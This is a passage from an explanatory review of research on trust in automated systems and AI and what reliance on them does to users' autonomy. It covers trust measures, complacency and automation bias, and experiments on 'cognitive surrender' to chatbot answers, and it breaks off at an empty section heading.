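# How trust in automation affects the autonomy of people who rely on automated systems

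## What trust, reliance and autonomy mean

Automated systems find routes, fly aircraft, flag tumours and draft letters, and the people who use them have to decide how much to rely on them. Psychologists and engineers have studied that decision since the 1980s, mostly as "trust in automation", where automation means technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process. They worried mainly about accidents. Another concern is autonomy, or whether people who rely on such systems still run their own affairs. Writers on the two concerns use many of the same terms, but often with different meanings.

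A woman driving in an unfamiliar place followed her satellite navigation device's directions into a swamp. "I don't know the area at all", she said, so she had assumed the road was fine. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected and coded 158 news reports of accidents and mishaps, including hers. In 37% of cases, the reports did not show whether the person was a local or a visitor. Of the remaining incidents, 78% involved visitors. This figure should be interpreted with care, since people probably use navigation more away from home and newspapers favour dramatic stories. Milder problems are routine. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, reports that cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street in the Swiss town of Herisau keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles. These examples and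 figures show what drivers did and what happened as a result, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how much the drivers trusted their devices, or the drivers' autonomy.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Most researchers use the definition in *Trust in Automation* by Lee and See (2004), who describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". On her own street, the driver knows every turning, so it makes no difference whether she trusts the device. On an aimless drive in daylight with a full tank, she may be unsure where the next turn leads, but she has nothing to lose by taking it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that if either the uncertainty or the risk is removed, "certainty and control" replace trust. They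 add that harm is possible whether people rely on the machine or on themselves. This was true for the driver in a strange place, where her own sense of direction could also have been wrong.

Lee and See separate trust from the behaviour it can lead to, such as the driver's turn into the swamp. They do so because earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to be vulnerable (as in the 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman), and even for the state of being at risk. To sort out these meanings, they borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver believes the maps are accurate, feels safe following them, intends to follow them, and turns. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, the driver's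 feeling of safety. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Reliance is behaviour: letting a system act, or adopting its output. Kohn and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean not stepping in. The driver's trip illustrates more specific behaviours. She delegated the route-finding to the device when she typed in her destination, though she could have done it herself with a map. She complied with the device when she followed its instruction to turn. Slowing down to look at the road surface would have been verification.

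People can rely on systems they do not trust much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, point out that someone may have a low opinion of a system but have to use it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human instructors more credible sources of knowledge than AI, yet relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. That evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, and covers trust and reliance but not autonomy. Trust can also change without much change in reliance. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's actual reliability but had little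 effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Behavior alone therefore doesn't show whether someone trusts a system. Records of conversations with chatbots have the same limit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they preserve what users say next but leave private beliefs largely unobserved. Even the driver's own explanation, "I don't know the area at all," is ambiguous, because the driver could have trusted the device or had nothing else to go by.

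### Too much, too little, and calibrated

A user over-relies by accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. The woman who drove into the swamp over-relied. If that made her so wary that she ignored a correct detour around a closed bridge the following week, she would be under-relying.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underutilisation "disuse". Misuse in this sense involves no bad intent. It includes failures to monitor a system as well as biased decisions. Lee and See illustrate it with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene after a navigation fault. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse is commonly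 caused by false alarms. They also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A user's misuse may therefore begin with a designer's or manager's decision.

These terms all describe behaviour. Lee and See describe the attitude as overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, distrust when it falls short, and calibrated trust when the two match.

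| | Too much | Too little | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Overtrust | Distrust | Calibrated trust |
| Pattern of use | Misuse | Disuse | Appropriate use |
| Response to one output | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but other factors can keep people from acting on their attitudes, so the rows of the table need not correspond.

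A system's average reliability is the wrong target for trust. Suppose a device gives sound directions 99 times in 100. A driver who trusts it highly has an attitude that fits its record, but if she follows all 100 directions, she has still over-relied once, and that one error may be dangerous. Raees and Papangelis point out that appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad, and that people who go along with an accurate system will do well without ever doing this. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue that trust should keep up with the system's reliability in the current situation. They warn that it may be well calibrated for some situations and badly for others, especially new ones.

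Lee and See also say that trust has good "resolution" when it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and "specificity" when it attaches to a particular function instead of the whole machine. The driver needed specificity, which would have meant trusting the device about where a road runs but doubting it about whether a car can get down it. Among the incidents whose technical cause Lin and colleagues could classify, missing or wrong information about a mapped road, such as its surface, width or overhead clearance, played a part in 64, or 53%. Roads or other features that were missing from the map or wrongly mapped accounted for 5.

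Ordinary use may not teach people the limitations of an automated system. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study by Beggiato and others, in which 15 people drove a fixed route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car in front. Trust, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers forgot limitations they had not encountered on the road. Walker and colleagues conclude that experience should be measured by the kinds of situation a driver has encountered, not by kilometres driven.

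### Autonomy in four parts

Calibration affects whether the driver reaches her destination. Autonomy is separate, because she could arrive safely having decided almost nothing, or think hard about every turn and still end up in the swamp.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which means setting goals that reflect one's own values and governing one's actions accordingly. It also notes that there is no agreed definition for interactions between people and AI. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers from 32 years of research on human-computer interaction. Those papers use "autonomy" and "agency" variously for the sense of having caused something, material influence over a situation, and outcomes that fit one's values, and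 few define either word. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) gives a more usable account, dividing autonomy into independence, choice, control and identity. Slightly adapted for the question of reliance, the four parts are control over what is done, independent judgement, the ability to act unaided, and action on one's own values.

Control over what is done means being able to steer, stop or change what happens. The driver had it throughout, with her hands on the wheel and her foot near the brake. If she were instead in a driverless taxi that she could not stop, in a town she knows well, she might see a wrong turn coming, know the right one and want to take it, but be unable to do anything. She would have lost control but kept the other three parts. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that a user may also have the final choice over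 whether to use an AI system's output and still lack control over the resulting action.

Independent judgement means reaching one's own view of what to do. The driver seems to have given this up when she assumed the road was fine because the device had chosen it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-like AI, treats the issue as one of who makes a decision, rather than whether the beliefs behind it are accurate. A driver can therefore give up her judgement even when the journey goes perfectly.

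People can act unaided if they can still do the task when the device is off. A careful driver who can no longer plan a route herself may still check each navigation instruction against the road signs and overrule the bad ones, but she cannot find her way home once the battery dies.

A person acts on their own values when what gets done serves what they care about. Every Easter, holiday traffic blocks the A13 motorway at San Bernardino in Switzerland, navigation systems redirect cars through the surrounding villages, and the residents cannot get through. Some drivers might rather sit in the jam than clog a village. If such a driver never learns what the detour does to the village, her trip serves a priority she would have rejected, even though she keeps control of her car, can judge the turns and could read a map.

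The parts of autonomy overlap, as Wilson acknowledges about his own four. A driver who deliberately takes the slower road is exercising control, judgement and values at once. Distinguishing the parts still prevents evidence about one from being mistaken for evidence about another. Evidence that drivers forget how to navigate, for example, does not show that they have stopped choosing where to go.

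Asking people whether they feel autonomous is not enough to establish whether they are. *Situating Vulnerability* notes that someone whose judgement has gradually shifted to a system over months "may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement". Bennett and colleagues likewise distinguish between experiencing autonomy and materially having it. According to Wilson, a major gap is the lack of a way to tell whether a design actually supports a user's autonomy. Most research on trust in automation measures trust or reliance, so autonomy has to be inferred.

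### When "autonomy" means the machine

Many papers on trust and autonomy are about the autonomy of machines, because engineers commonly use "autonomy" to mean a property of a machine, or the machine itself. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, study trust in "human-autonomy teaming", where the autonomy is the aircraft's. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), autonomy is chiefly robots' freedom in how they pursue a mission. Kohn and colleagues, whose review is the main guide to measuring trust, also use the word only for machines, and they distinguish autonomy from automation by whether the machine governs itself.

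A paper on "trust in autonomy" is usually about whether people trust a self-directing machine, not whether those people remain self-directing. The same ambiguity affected Bennett and colleagues' search for papers in human-computer interaction, even though that field is devoted to human users. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "agency" and "autonomy" and found 207 papers. They discarded 46 of these, more than a fifth, because they did not discuss human agency or autonomy. One was about autonomous braking and another was about parrots.

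The autonomy of a machine and the autonomy of its users are sometimes related. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, treats the two as in conflict and calls for developers to monitor the conflict. Wilson sees a significant risk that people lose autonomy as the robots they work with gain it. Supporting that claim requires evidence about the people themselves. A driverless taxi, for example, has far more machine autonomy than a navigation device, yet it may well give a blind passenger more control over her day.

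### The chain in dispute

The three terms form a chain in which trust leads to reliance and reliance changes autonomy. There are three competing views of this chain. The first is that trust leads people to accept what a system offers without thinking it through, and so to give up their own judgement. The second is that trust serves autonomy when it matches what the system can do, because it lets people hand over tasks on their own terms and keep their attention for what matters to them. The third is that reliance depends less on trust than on circumstances such as time pressure, effort and the lack of an alternative. On this view, the driver who followed the device into the swamp may not have trusted it much.

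## How trust in automation is measured

Choosing between these views requires a measure of trust that is separate from reliance. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask people about it, watch their behavior, or measure their physiological responses.

Kohn, de Visser, Wiese, Lee and Shaw wrote their 2021 review for researchers choosing among these methods. They complain that too many researchers use a few popular questionnaires or untested ones of their own, then report the result as "trust" regardless of which aspect of trust they measured. The review does not test how trust affects users' autonomy, and none of the measures it covers was designed to measure autonomy.

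The reviewers ran 37 keyword searches in three databases (PsycINFO, ACM and IEEE), covering work from 1970 to June 2020. They left "robot" and "machine" out of the keywords to keep the number of results manageable, but still got 41,923, most of them irrelevant. They found another 27 papers in the reference lists of three earlier works, and four experts suggested more than 300, many of them duplicates. To be included, a paper had to be empirical and in English, concern people interacting with automated or autonomous systems, set out to measure their trust in those systems, and report a significance test for the trust measure. The reviewers accepted a measure designed for robots only if someone had also used it on automation without a physical body.

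The paper counts 30 measures, although its tables list 29: 16 self-report, nine behavioural and four physiological. The total is only approximate, because one of the self-report entries, "custom scales", covers every questionnaire that researchers created themselves.

### One cycle of trust

Kohn and colleagues sort the measures using Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust in organisations. One of the model's six parts is trust itself, and the other five are what comes before trust, surrounds it and follows from it. Lee and See's account of trust is at least as influential in this field, but they do not link its parts to particular measures.

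Researchers use questionnaires to measure how trustworthy people think an automated system is. In Mayer's model, this perception covers ability, integrity (whether the other party keeps to acceptable principles) and benevolence (whether its motives match one's own). Integrity and benevolence fit a colleague better than a machine, so Lee and See translated the three into performance, process and purpose. For example, an airport security officer given an aid that flags suspected weapons in X-ray images of bags would start by considering how many weapons it catches, how it picks them out, and why someone built it. One questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, lets respondents skip any question that does not apply to the machine.

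Participants arrive with a propensity to trust, a stable readiness that comes from their culture, experience and personality. This propensity matters most before they have seen the automated aid at work, and less as they gain experience with it. Researchers therefore measure it beforehand, often with six questions from Merritt and Ilgen (2008). If they repeat the questions at the end, they can compare the trust participants arrived with to the trust they acquired.

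In this model, the screener's trust comes from his propensity to trust and his view of the aid. Trust here means a willingness, still only theoretical, to let the aid decide about a bag. Researchers usually measure it by asking him how much he trusts the aid. Recordings of brain activity might one day measure trust without relying on his introspection.

Whether a baggage officer acts on his willingness to rely on an automated aid depends on the risk he perceives, such as a gun getting onto a plane. Kohn and colleagues do not review measures of risk, because risk is part of the situation, but they list sweating and heart rate as reflecting both trust and perceived risk. A jump in the officer's heart rate could therefore mean that he doubts the aid or that the bag frightens him.

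If a baggage screener's trust in a screening aid outweighs the risk, he acts on the aid's output. Letting a suitcase through because the aid doesn't flag it is reliance, in the narrow sense of not stepping in. If the aid flags a rucksack and he sends it for a hand search, that is compliance. Behavioural measures record these actions.

Some researchers have measured trust by task performance, such as how many bags a security officer and an automated aid together correctly sort as dangerous or harmless. Kohn and colleagues accept this measure only under strictly controlled conditions, with an aid that never errs, because a skilled officer can score well while ignoring the aid.

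The outcome affects how capable the screener thinks the aid is, and the cycle starts again. If three flagged bags in a row contain only hairdryers, he will probably think less of it. He is more likely to learn about false alarms than misses, however. Someone opens the flagged bags, but if he and the aid both miss a weapon, he may never find out, and his trust in the aid could grow as a result.

The cycle helps explain why different measures of "trust" often give conflicting results. An officer may rate the aid highly on a questionnaire in the morning, then overrule it all afternoon because of a security alert. Both measurements can be accurate, since the questionnaire measures his attitude and the log records his risk-taking.

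### The main questionnaires

The most widely used published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12, which treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale.

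Measuring trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale may be a mistake. Some researchers have found that the two vary separately and affect behaviour differently. An officer who uses an automated aid can find it highly dependable and still be very wary of it, perhaps because he knows how much damage one miss would do. A single scale would place him in the middle, close to a colleague who has no strong feelings about the aid.

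Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also found evidence that the checklist skews answers toward positive ratings, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019). A consistent skew would have little effect on a comparison between two versions of the aid, but it would seriously weaken a claim, based on the scores alone, that officers trust the aid too much. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates the checklist as meeting 46% of the guidelines for developing a scale. Jian and colleagues never defined trust. They also tested single words during development and then turned them into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

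Lee and Moray's scale is much shorter, with one question each on the system's predictability, its dependability, and the user's faith and trust in it. The answers on predictability and dependability followed the same pattern as the answers on trust, which may be why many later researchers kept only the trust question. In 1994 Lee and Moray paired a question about trust ("How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?") with one about the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, on the theory that operators weigh one against the other.

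The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, has nine items about how well users understand a system and how well they think it performs. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) explain that American defence researchers developed it because they had been judging trust by watching whether people relied on a system. Kohn and colleagues class it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness only. An officer who screens baggage with an automated aid could score high because he understands the aid and thinks it works well, and still be unwilling to let it clear a bag.

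Körber's 2019 scale has 19 items, including ones on reliability, understanding, familiarity with similar systems and the developers' intentions ("The developers take my well-being seriously"). Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system "irrespective of the ability to monitor or to intervene". This definition is awkward for a study of autonomy, because an officer who can overrule the aid and one who cannot might get the same score. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) rates the scale at 62%, not counting two items that Körber added after the analysis. Some items, such as "Automated systems generally work well", concern machines in general, so a total over all 19 mixes an officer's general propensity to trust machines, his view of this aid and his trust in it.

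Researchers most often measure trust with questions they write themselves. In an earlier count cited by Kohn and colleagues, custom scales made up 31% of the trust measures examined, and most of them had a single question. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on human-robot interaction, found custom questions in 26.5% of articles and validated tools in 20.6%. Without testing, researchers can't know what a new question measures, and differences in wording make studies hard to compare.

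Long trust questionnaires force researchers to interrupt the task or wait until it is over, when memories have faded and changes in trust have gone unrecorded. In research on mental workload, one question did as well as a standard six-item questionnaire, and repeated use of the longer form raised people's workload by 18%. Researchers can instead ask participants to report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, either at a signal or whenever they like. Kohn and colleagues suggest that researchers who need a single question should take it from an established scale and cite the source.

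### Behaviour and the body

Behavioural measures avoid the interruptions, since a computer can log every decision. The review lists nine. In the officer's case they might look like this:

| Measure | What researchers record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | He follows the aid's alarms | He saw the weapon himself |
| Reliance (not stepping in) | He lets unflagged bags pass | He is too busy to look |
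| Decision time | He accepts or rejects an alarm quickly | The image is easy to read |
| Response time | He reacts slowly to a problem that the aid should have handled | He is tired |
| Team performance | He and the aid sort most bags correctly | He is a skilled screener |
| Trust game | He stakes money on the aid as a partner in a separate game | He likes to gamble |
| Delegation | He hands bags over to the aid | The queue is long |
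| Intervention | He takes bags back from the aid | His shift is quiet |
| Verification | He double-checks the aid's verdict | Checking is cheap, or he is bored |

More of any of the first seven counts as a sign of trust, while intervention and verification count as signs of distrust. As the right-hand column shows, factors other than trust can affect all of these measures. An officer facing a long queue may let the aid's verdicts stand because he is too busy to check them, and a researcher who reads only the log will conclude that he trusts it. Risk makes trust look lower than it is, because people rely more on themselves when the stakes are high. During a security alert, the officer may open bags that the aid has cleared, even though his opinion of the aid hasn't changed.

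Researchers can lose more information in the analysis. If the officer follows four alarms out of five, they usually record a rate of 0.8, whether he refused the first alarm and then followed the rest or refused the last one after a false alarm. Rates are also hard to compare between kinds of system. With an aid that gives recommendations, the officer accepts or rejects each one, but with a machine that runs the whole checkpoint, he has to decide whether to take over completely. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing any behavioural measure with a questionnaire to separate the effect of trust from that of workload or other factors. They found that few researchers do this.

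Eye tracking has the best support of the four physiological measures. People look less often at a machine's work when they trust the machine, so the share of time that the officer spends looking at the aid's part of the screen gives a continuous, unobtrusive measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using sweat or heart rate as a main measure of trust, and against using brain recordings in routine experiments until researchers have validated them further.

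### Ceding and keeping control

Delegation, intervention and verification are the measures of trust that come closest to measuring autonomy, because a log of them shows whether the person or the system was deciding. Suppose an airport gives a security officer a switch that lets an automated screening aid clear bags by itself. The officer delegates when he turns it on, giving up control over those bags, and intervenes when he turns it off to take control back. If he leaves it on but calls up the image of a bag that the aid has cleared, he is verifying, and still judging that bag himself.

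Ordinary compliance and reliance records do not show why a person agreed with the machine. A security officer who sends a flagged rucksack for a search may be deferring to the screening aid, or he may have spotted a knife first. Some researchers deal with this by having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, then counting only the cases in which the two differ and the person switches. This method tells us something about independent judgement, but it cannot show whether the person reconsidered or just gave in.

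The three control measures can also reflect things other than trust. The officer may delegate the easy bags because he wants to concentrate on the difficult ones, or because his supervisor told him to, and the log would be the same either way. If he never intervened, he may have been content, or he may have had no switch. How often people verify depends partly on how much time it takes. In one experiment that Kohn and colleagues describe, participants lost 30 seconds for each check, and people who check less under such a rule may trust the machine no more than before.

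The records also stop when the task ends, so they cannot show whether the officer could still find a weapon with the aid switched off, or whether he would endorse the way the aid sorts passengers' bags. Of the four parts of autonomy, these behaviours bear on control and, to some degree, judgement.

### New uses of old scales

Since the review, researchers have extended the questionnaires from factory controllers and autopilots to chatbots and other AI. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports testing Jian's checklist on 540 Americans, who read short descriptions of AI applications such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Some read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and others about one that did not. The better systems scored much higher, by about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

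A general tendency to trust machines usually predicted trust in the AI, but a general tendency to trust other people mostly did not. Mayer's model was developed for trust between people in organisations, so when it is applied to the officer, "propensity" has to mean a propensity to trust machines. The answers also fell into two related groups, roughly the trust items and the distrust items. This fits the suspicion that trust and distrust are separate, but the researchers point out that the reversed wording of the distrust items could produce the same split.

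A shorter version of the checklist keeps three statements, about being confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, scores on the short form also distinguished good systems from bad ones. Scores on both versions predicted how willing people said they were to follow the system's recommendations. Everyone responded to a written description, so the studies measured trust and intended reliance but not actual reliance or autonomy.

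*Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on AI assistants that ask users clarifying questions before answering, has already used the short form. It also included a question about whether participants felt they needed to double-check the assistant's plans. This question doesn't measure whether they actually checked, but it is a step toward measuring verification and trust together.

Other researchers rewrite the items. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) replaces "the system" with "this AI agent" in statements from Jian's checklist. This can change what an item means, because "deceptive" can literally describe what a chatbot wrote but hardly applies to a steam pump. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) pools 63 items from scales for trust in automation, robots and other people, rewords them for generative AI, and adds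 nine more after interviews and focus groups. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers Jian's checklist, warns that altering parts of a questionnaire can easily undo its validation.

A more serious problem for studying autonomy is that some new scales count autonomy, or the loss of it, as part of trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists recent examples, including scales that treat "autonomy", "user control" or "suspension of critical judgment" as a component of trust. If a researcher used the last of these to test whether trust leads people to stop thinking critically, people who had stopped would score higher on trust by definition. A correlation would appear even if trust in the ordinary sense had no effect. A scale that includes user control has the opposite bias, because people who feel in control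 would score as more trusting. Lai and colleagues' own ten-item scale avoids both biases and covers capability, responsiveness to the user, and transparency. In a survey of 934 people in China, those who used AI more often scored higher on this scale, which is evidence about trust and reported use, not about autonomy.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to work out which trust scores should cause concern. They showed 938 people short videos about facial recognition for policing or for payments, gave them a nine-item trust questionnaire, and had them pick a phrase from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers treat the top answer as a sign of possible overtrust. That is a sensible reason to look closer, but a score cannot establish overtrust by itself because it does not measure what the system can do. For example,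 complete trust in a very good system may be closer to the right level than moderate trust in a bad one.

### Scales of user autonomy

If trust scales leave autonomy out, researchers can measure it separately and compare it with trust. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* describes the most thoroughly tested scale for this purpose. The scale draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation in which autonomy means feeling control over one's own decisions and actions. Three of its 12 items measure autonomy, and the rest cover competence and relatedness. Its developers tested it on 821 people in four studies, involving a banking chatbot, a powered glove for factory work, a voice assistant in a virtual-reality game and a rehabilitation robot. Answers to the autonomy items agreed well with one another in every study except the one with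 the glove.

The chatbot study measured felt autonomy and intention to use, but not trust. Participants had only watched a video of the bot, yet those who reported more autonomy were also more likely to want to use it (a correlation of 0.64) and to expect it to be useful (0.68). The autonomy items may therefore partly measure a general liking for the product. Trust questionnaires probably measure some of that liking too, so trust and autonomy scores could rise together without either causing the other.

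*Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate scale for each loss. Perceived loss of autonomy affected whether people accepted machines that took over shopping, and perceived loss of control had more influence on whether they accepted machines that took over driving. The study does not show how much autonomy anyone lost, but it gives a reason for measuring control separately from the rest of autonomy in questionnaires.

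Researchers who study writing with AI often combine control over the writing and getting the intended result into one measure. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) scored autonomy as the average of three participant ratings: whether they felt they were writing while the AI assisted, whether the result matched their intention and plan, and whether they had full control over the content. A writer who controlled little of the wording but got the letter she wanted could therefore score the same as one who controlled every word but ended up with a letter she had not intended.

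All of these scales record only how autonomous people feel, so they need to be paired with a measure of behaviour, for the same reason that trust questionnaires do. In a reasonable study, the officer would fill in both questionnaires after a shift, and researchers would compare his answers with the log of bags he delegated, took back and double-checked. He would then screen a batch with the aid switched off.

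## The view that trust leads people to give up their own judgement

According to this view, people who trust a system stop checking it and lose their independent judgement. They can still reject what the system offers, but they rarely have an opinion of their own to compare it with. People who hold this view worry most about systems that usually work, because those are the systems people come to trust.

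### How trust can hide errors

Suppose a hospital pharmacist starts using software that suggests doses and warns of dangerous drug combinations. At first she looks up every prescription herself. The software's suggestions keep matching what she finds, so she comes to trust it, and after a few months she looks up only one prescription in ten. She now misses most of the software's errors, and because she sees so few, she has no reason to trust it less or to go back to checking every prescription.

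If the software is wrong on one prescription in 100 and she checks them all, she finds an error about once every 100 prescriptions. If she checks a tenth of them, she finds one about once every 1,000, and the software seems ten times as reliable. She could avoid this mistake by counting only the prescriptions she had checked, because about one in 100 of those would still be wrong. The loop works only if she treats unchecked prescriptions as successes and the errors among them stay hidden. If a patient rang the next morning whenever the software got a dose wrong, she would learn its error rate without checking anything.

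Researchers have good evidence for the first step, that good performance leads to trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that reviews consistently find perceived accuracy to be a main source of both trust and reliance. It also says that trusting and using an AI more is rational when one judges it to be more accurate. So the pharmacist has done nothing wrong by trusting software that has agreed with her for months. On this view, the trouble begins when her trust leads her to check less.

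### Complacency and automation bias

The standard terms for what happens next are complacency and automation bias. The pharmacist is complacent if she stops watching for dangerous drug combinations because the software has been working well. If it then fails to warn her of one, she misses it, which is called an error of omission. She shows automation bias if she dispenses an adult dose for a child because the software suggested it, although the child's weight is on the chart in front of her. This is an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

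Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and proposed that attention plays a central part in both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A pharmacist with a ringing phone and a queue at the counter will turn to those because the software seems to be working well without her. Automation bias also depends partly on attention, since she can have the child's weight on her screen and not take it in. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure complacency.

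This account partly supports the first view, because someone whose attention has drifted never decided to hand over her judgement and is hard to describe as delegating on her own terms. But it also makes trust a smaller part of the explanation, since the pharmacist might check every prescription if the shop were empty. The experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed also concern reliance, in the form of monitoring and errors, and a lapse in monitoring is only indirect evidence about autonomy.

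### Cognitive surrender

Pharmacy software gives a dose or a warning, but a chatbot can also give an argument. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, think this makes a deeper kind of deference possible. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain. People can use it for "cognitive offloading", in which they hand over part of a problem but still direct the reasoning, as with a calculator. They can also fall into "cognitive surrender", in which a person "no longer constructs an answer, but adopts one generated by an external system".

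Surrender in this sense can be reasonable, and Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a statistically better system may even be the best policy. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred, and may mistake the AI's reasoning for their own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like AI, has since adopted the term and the contrast with offloading.

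Shaw and Nave looked for surrender by using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. They drew on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers have to work out what the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five. Participants answered seven questions of this type, adapted from the usual ones.

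In Study 1, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. 121 worked without AI, and the other 238 had a chatbot (ChatGPT, running GPT-4o) next to each question, which they could consult as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly selected questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants typed their own final answers, so they had full control over what they submitted.

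People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include questions on which people never opened the chat, and they opened it only a little more than half the time. When they consulted the AI, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

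Access to the AI also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who got more wrong answers from it. Participants got no feedback on how well they were doing, and it seems most did not work it out.

After the test, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI, taken from the checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Those who trusted it more had consulted it more often and followed its wrong answers more often. The odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high for a person who scored one standard deviation higher on trust. As a rough illustration, if someone with average trust followed 80% of wrong answers, someone one standard deviation above average would follow about 93%, and someone one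 standard deviation below would follow about 54%. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often.

Study 2 added a limit of 30 seconds per question for about half of its 485 participants. All of them could ask the AI for advice, except on one randomly placed question that served as a baseline. On that question, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice once they had asked for it (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). Trust again predicted following the AI, while intelligence and a liking for effortful thinking did not.

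In Study 2, the 170 participants who consulted the AI once or not at all did about as well as people without access to it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Among the 315 who used it more, those without a time limit answered 80.0% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The 315 frequent users scored about a point higher on trust than the others but did not differ from them on intelligence, so this is some of the better evidence that trust in particular leads people to give up their own judgement.

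In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to get people to use their own judgement again. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because participants received the money and the feedback together, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

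Even so, these motivated and informed participants followed more than half of the wrong answers. They did better than the other group when the AI was wrong (45.5% right against 30.7%), but incentives and feedback raised accuracy on the question without AI even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with answering alone, then, a wrong AI lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and about 19 points with them. That comparison rests on a single unaided question per person, but it fits the first view well, because people were plainly able to judge better than they did with a wrong AI.

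Shaw and Nave also pooled the three studies with a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 people. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had 4.36 times the odds of surrendering rather than correctly overriding the AI.

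### The loss of "I don't know"

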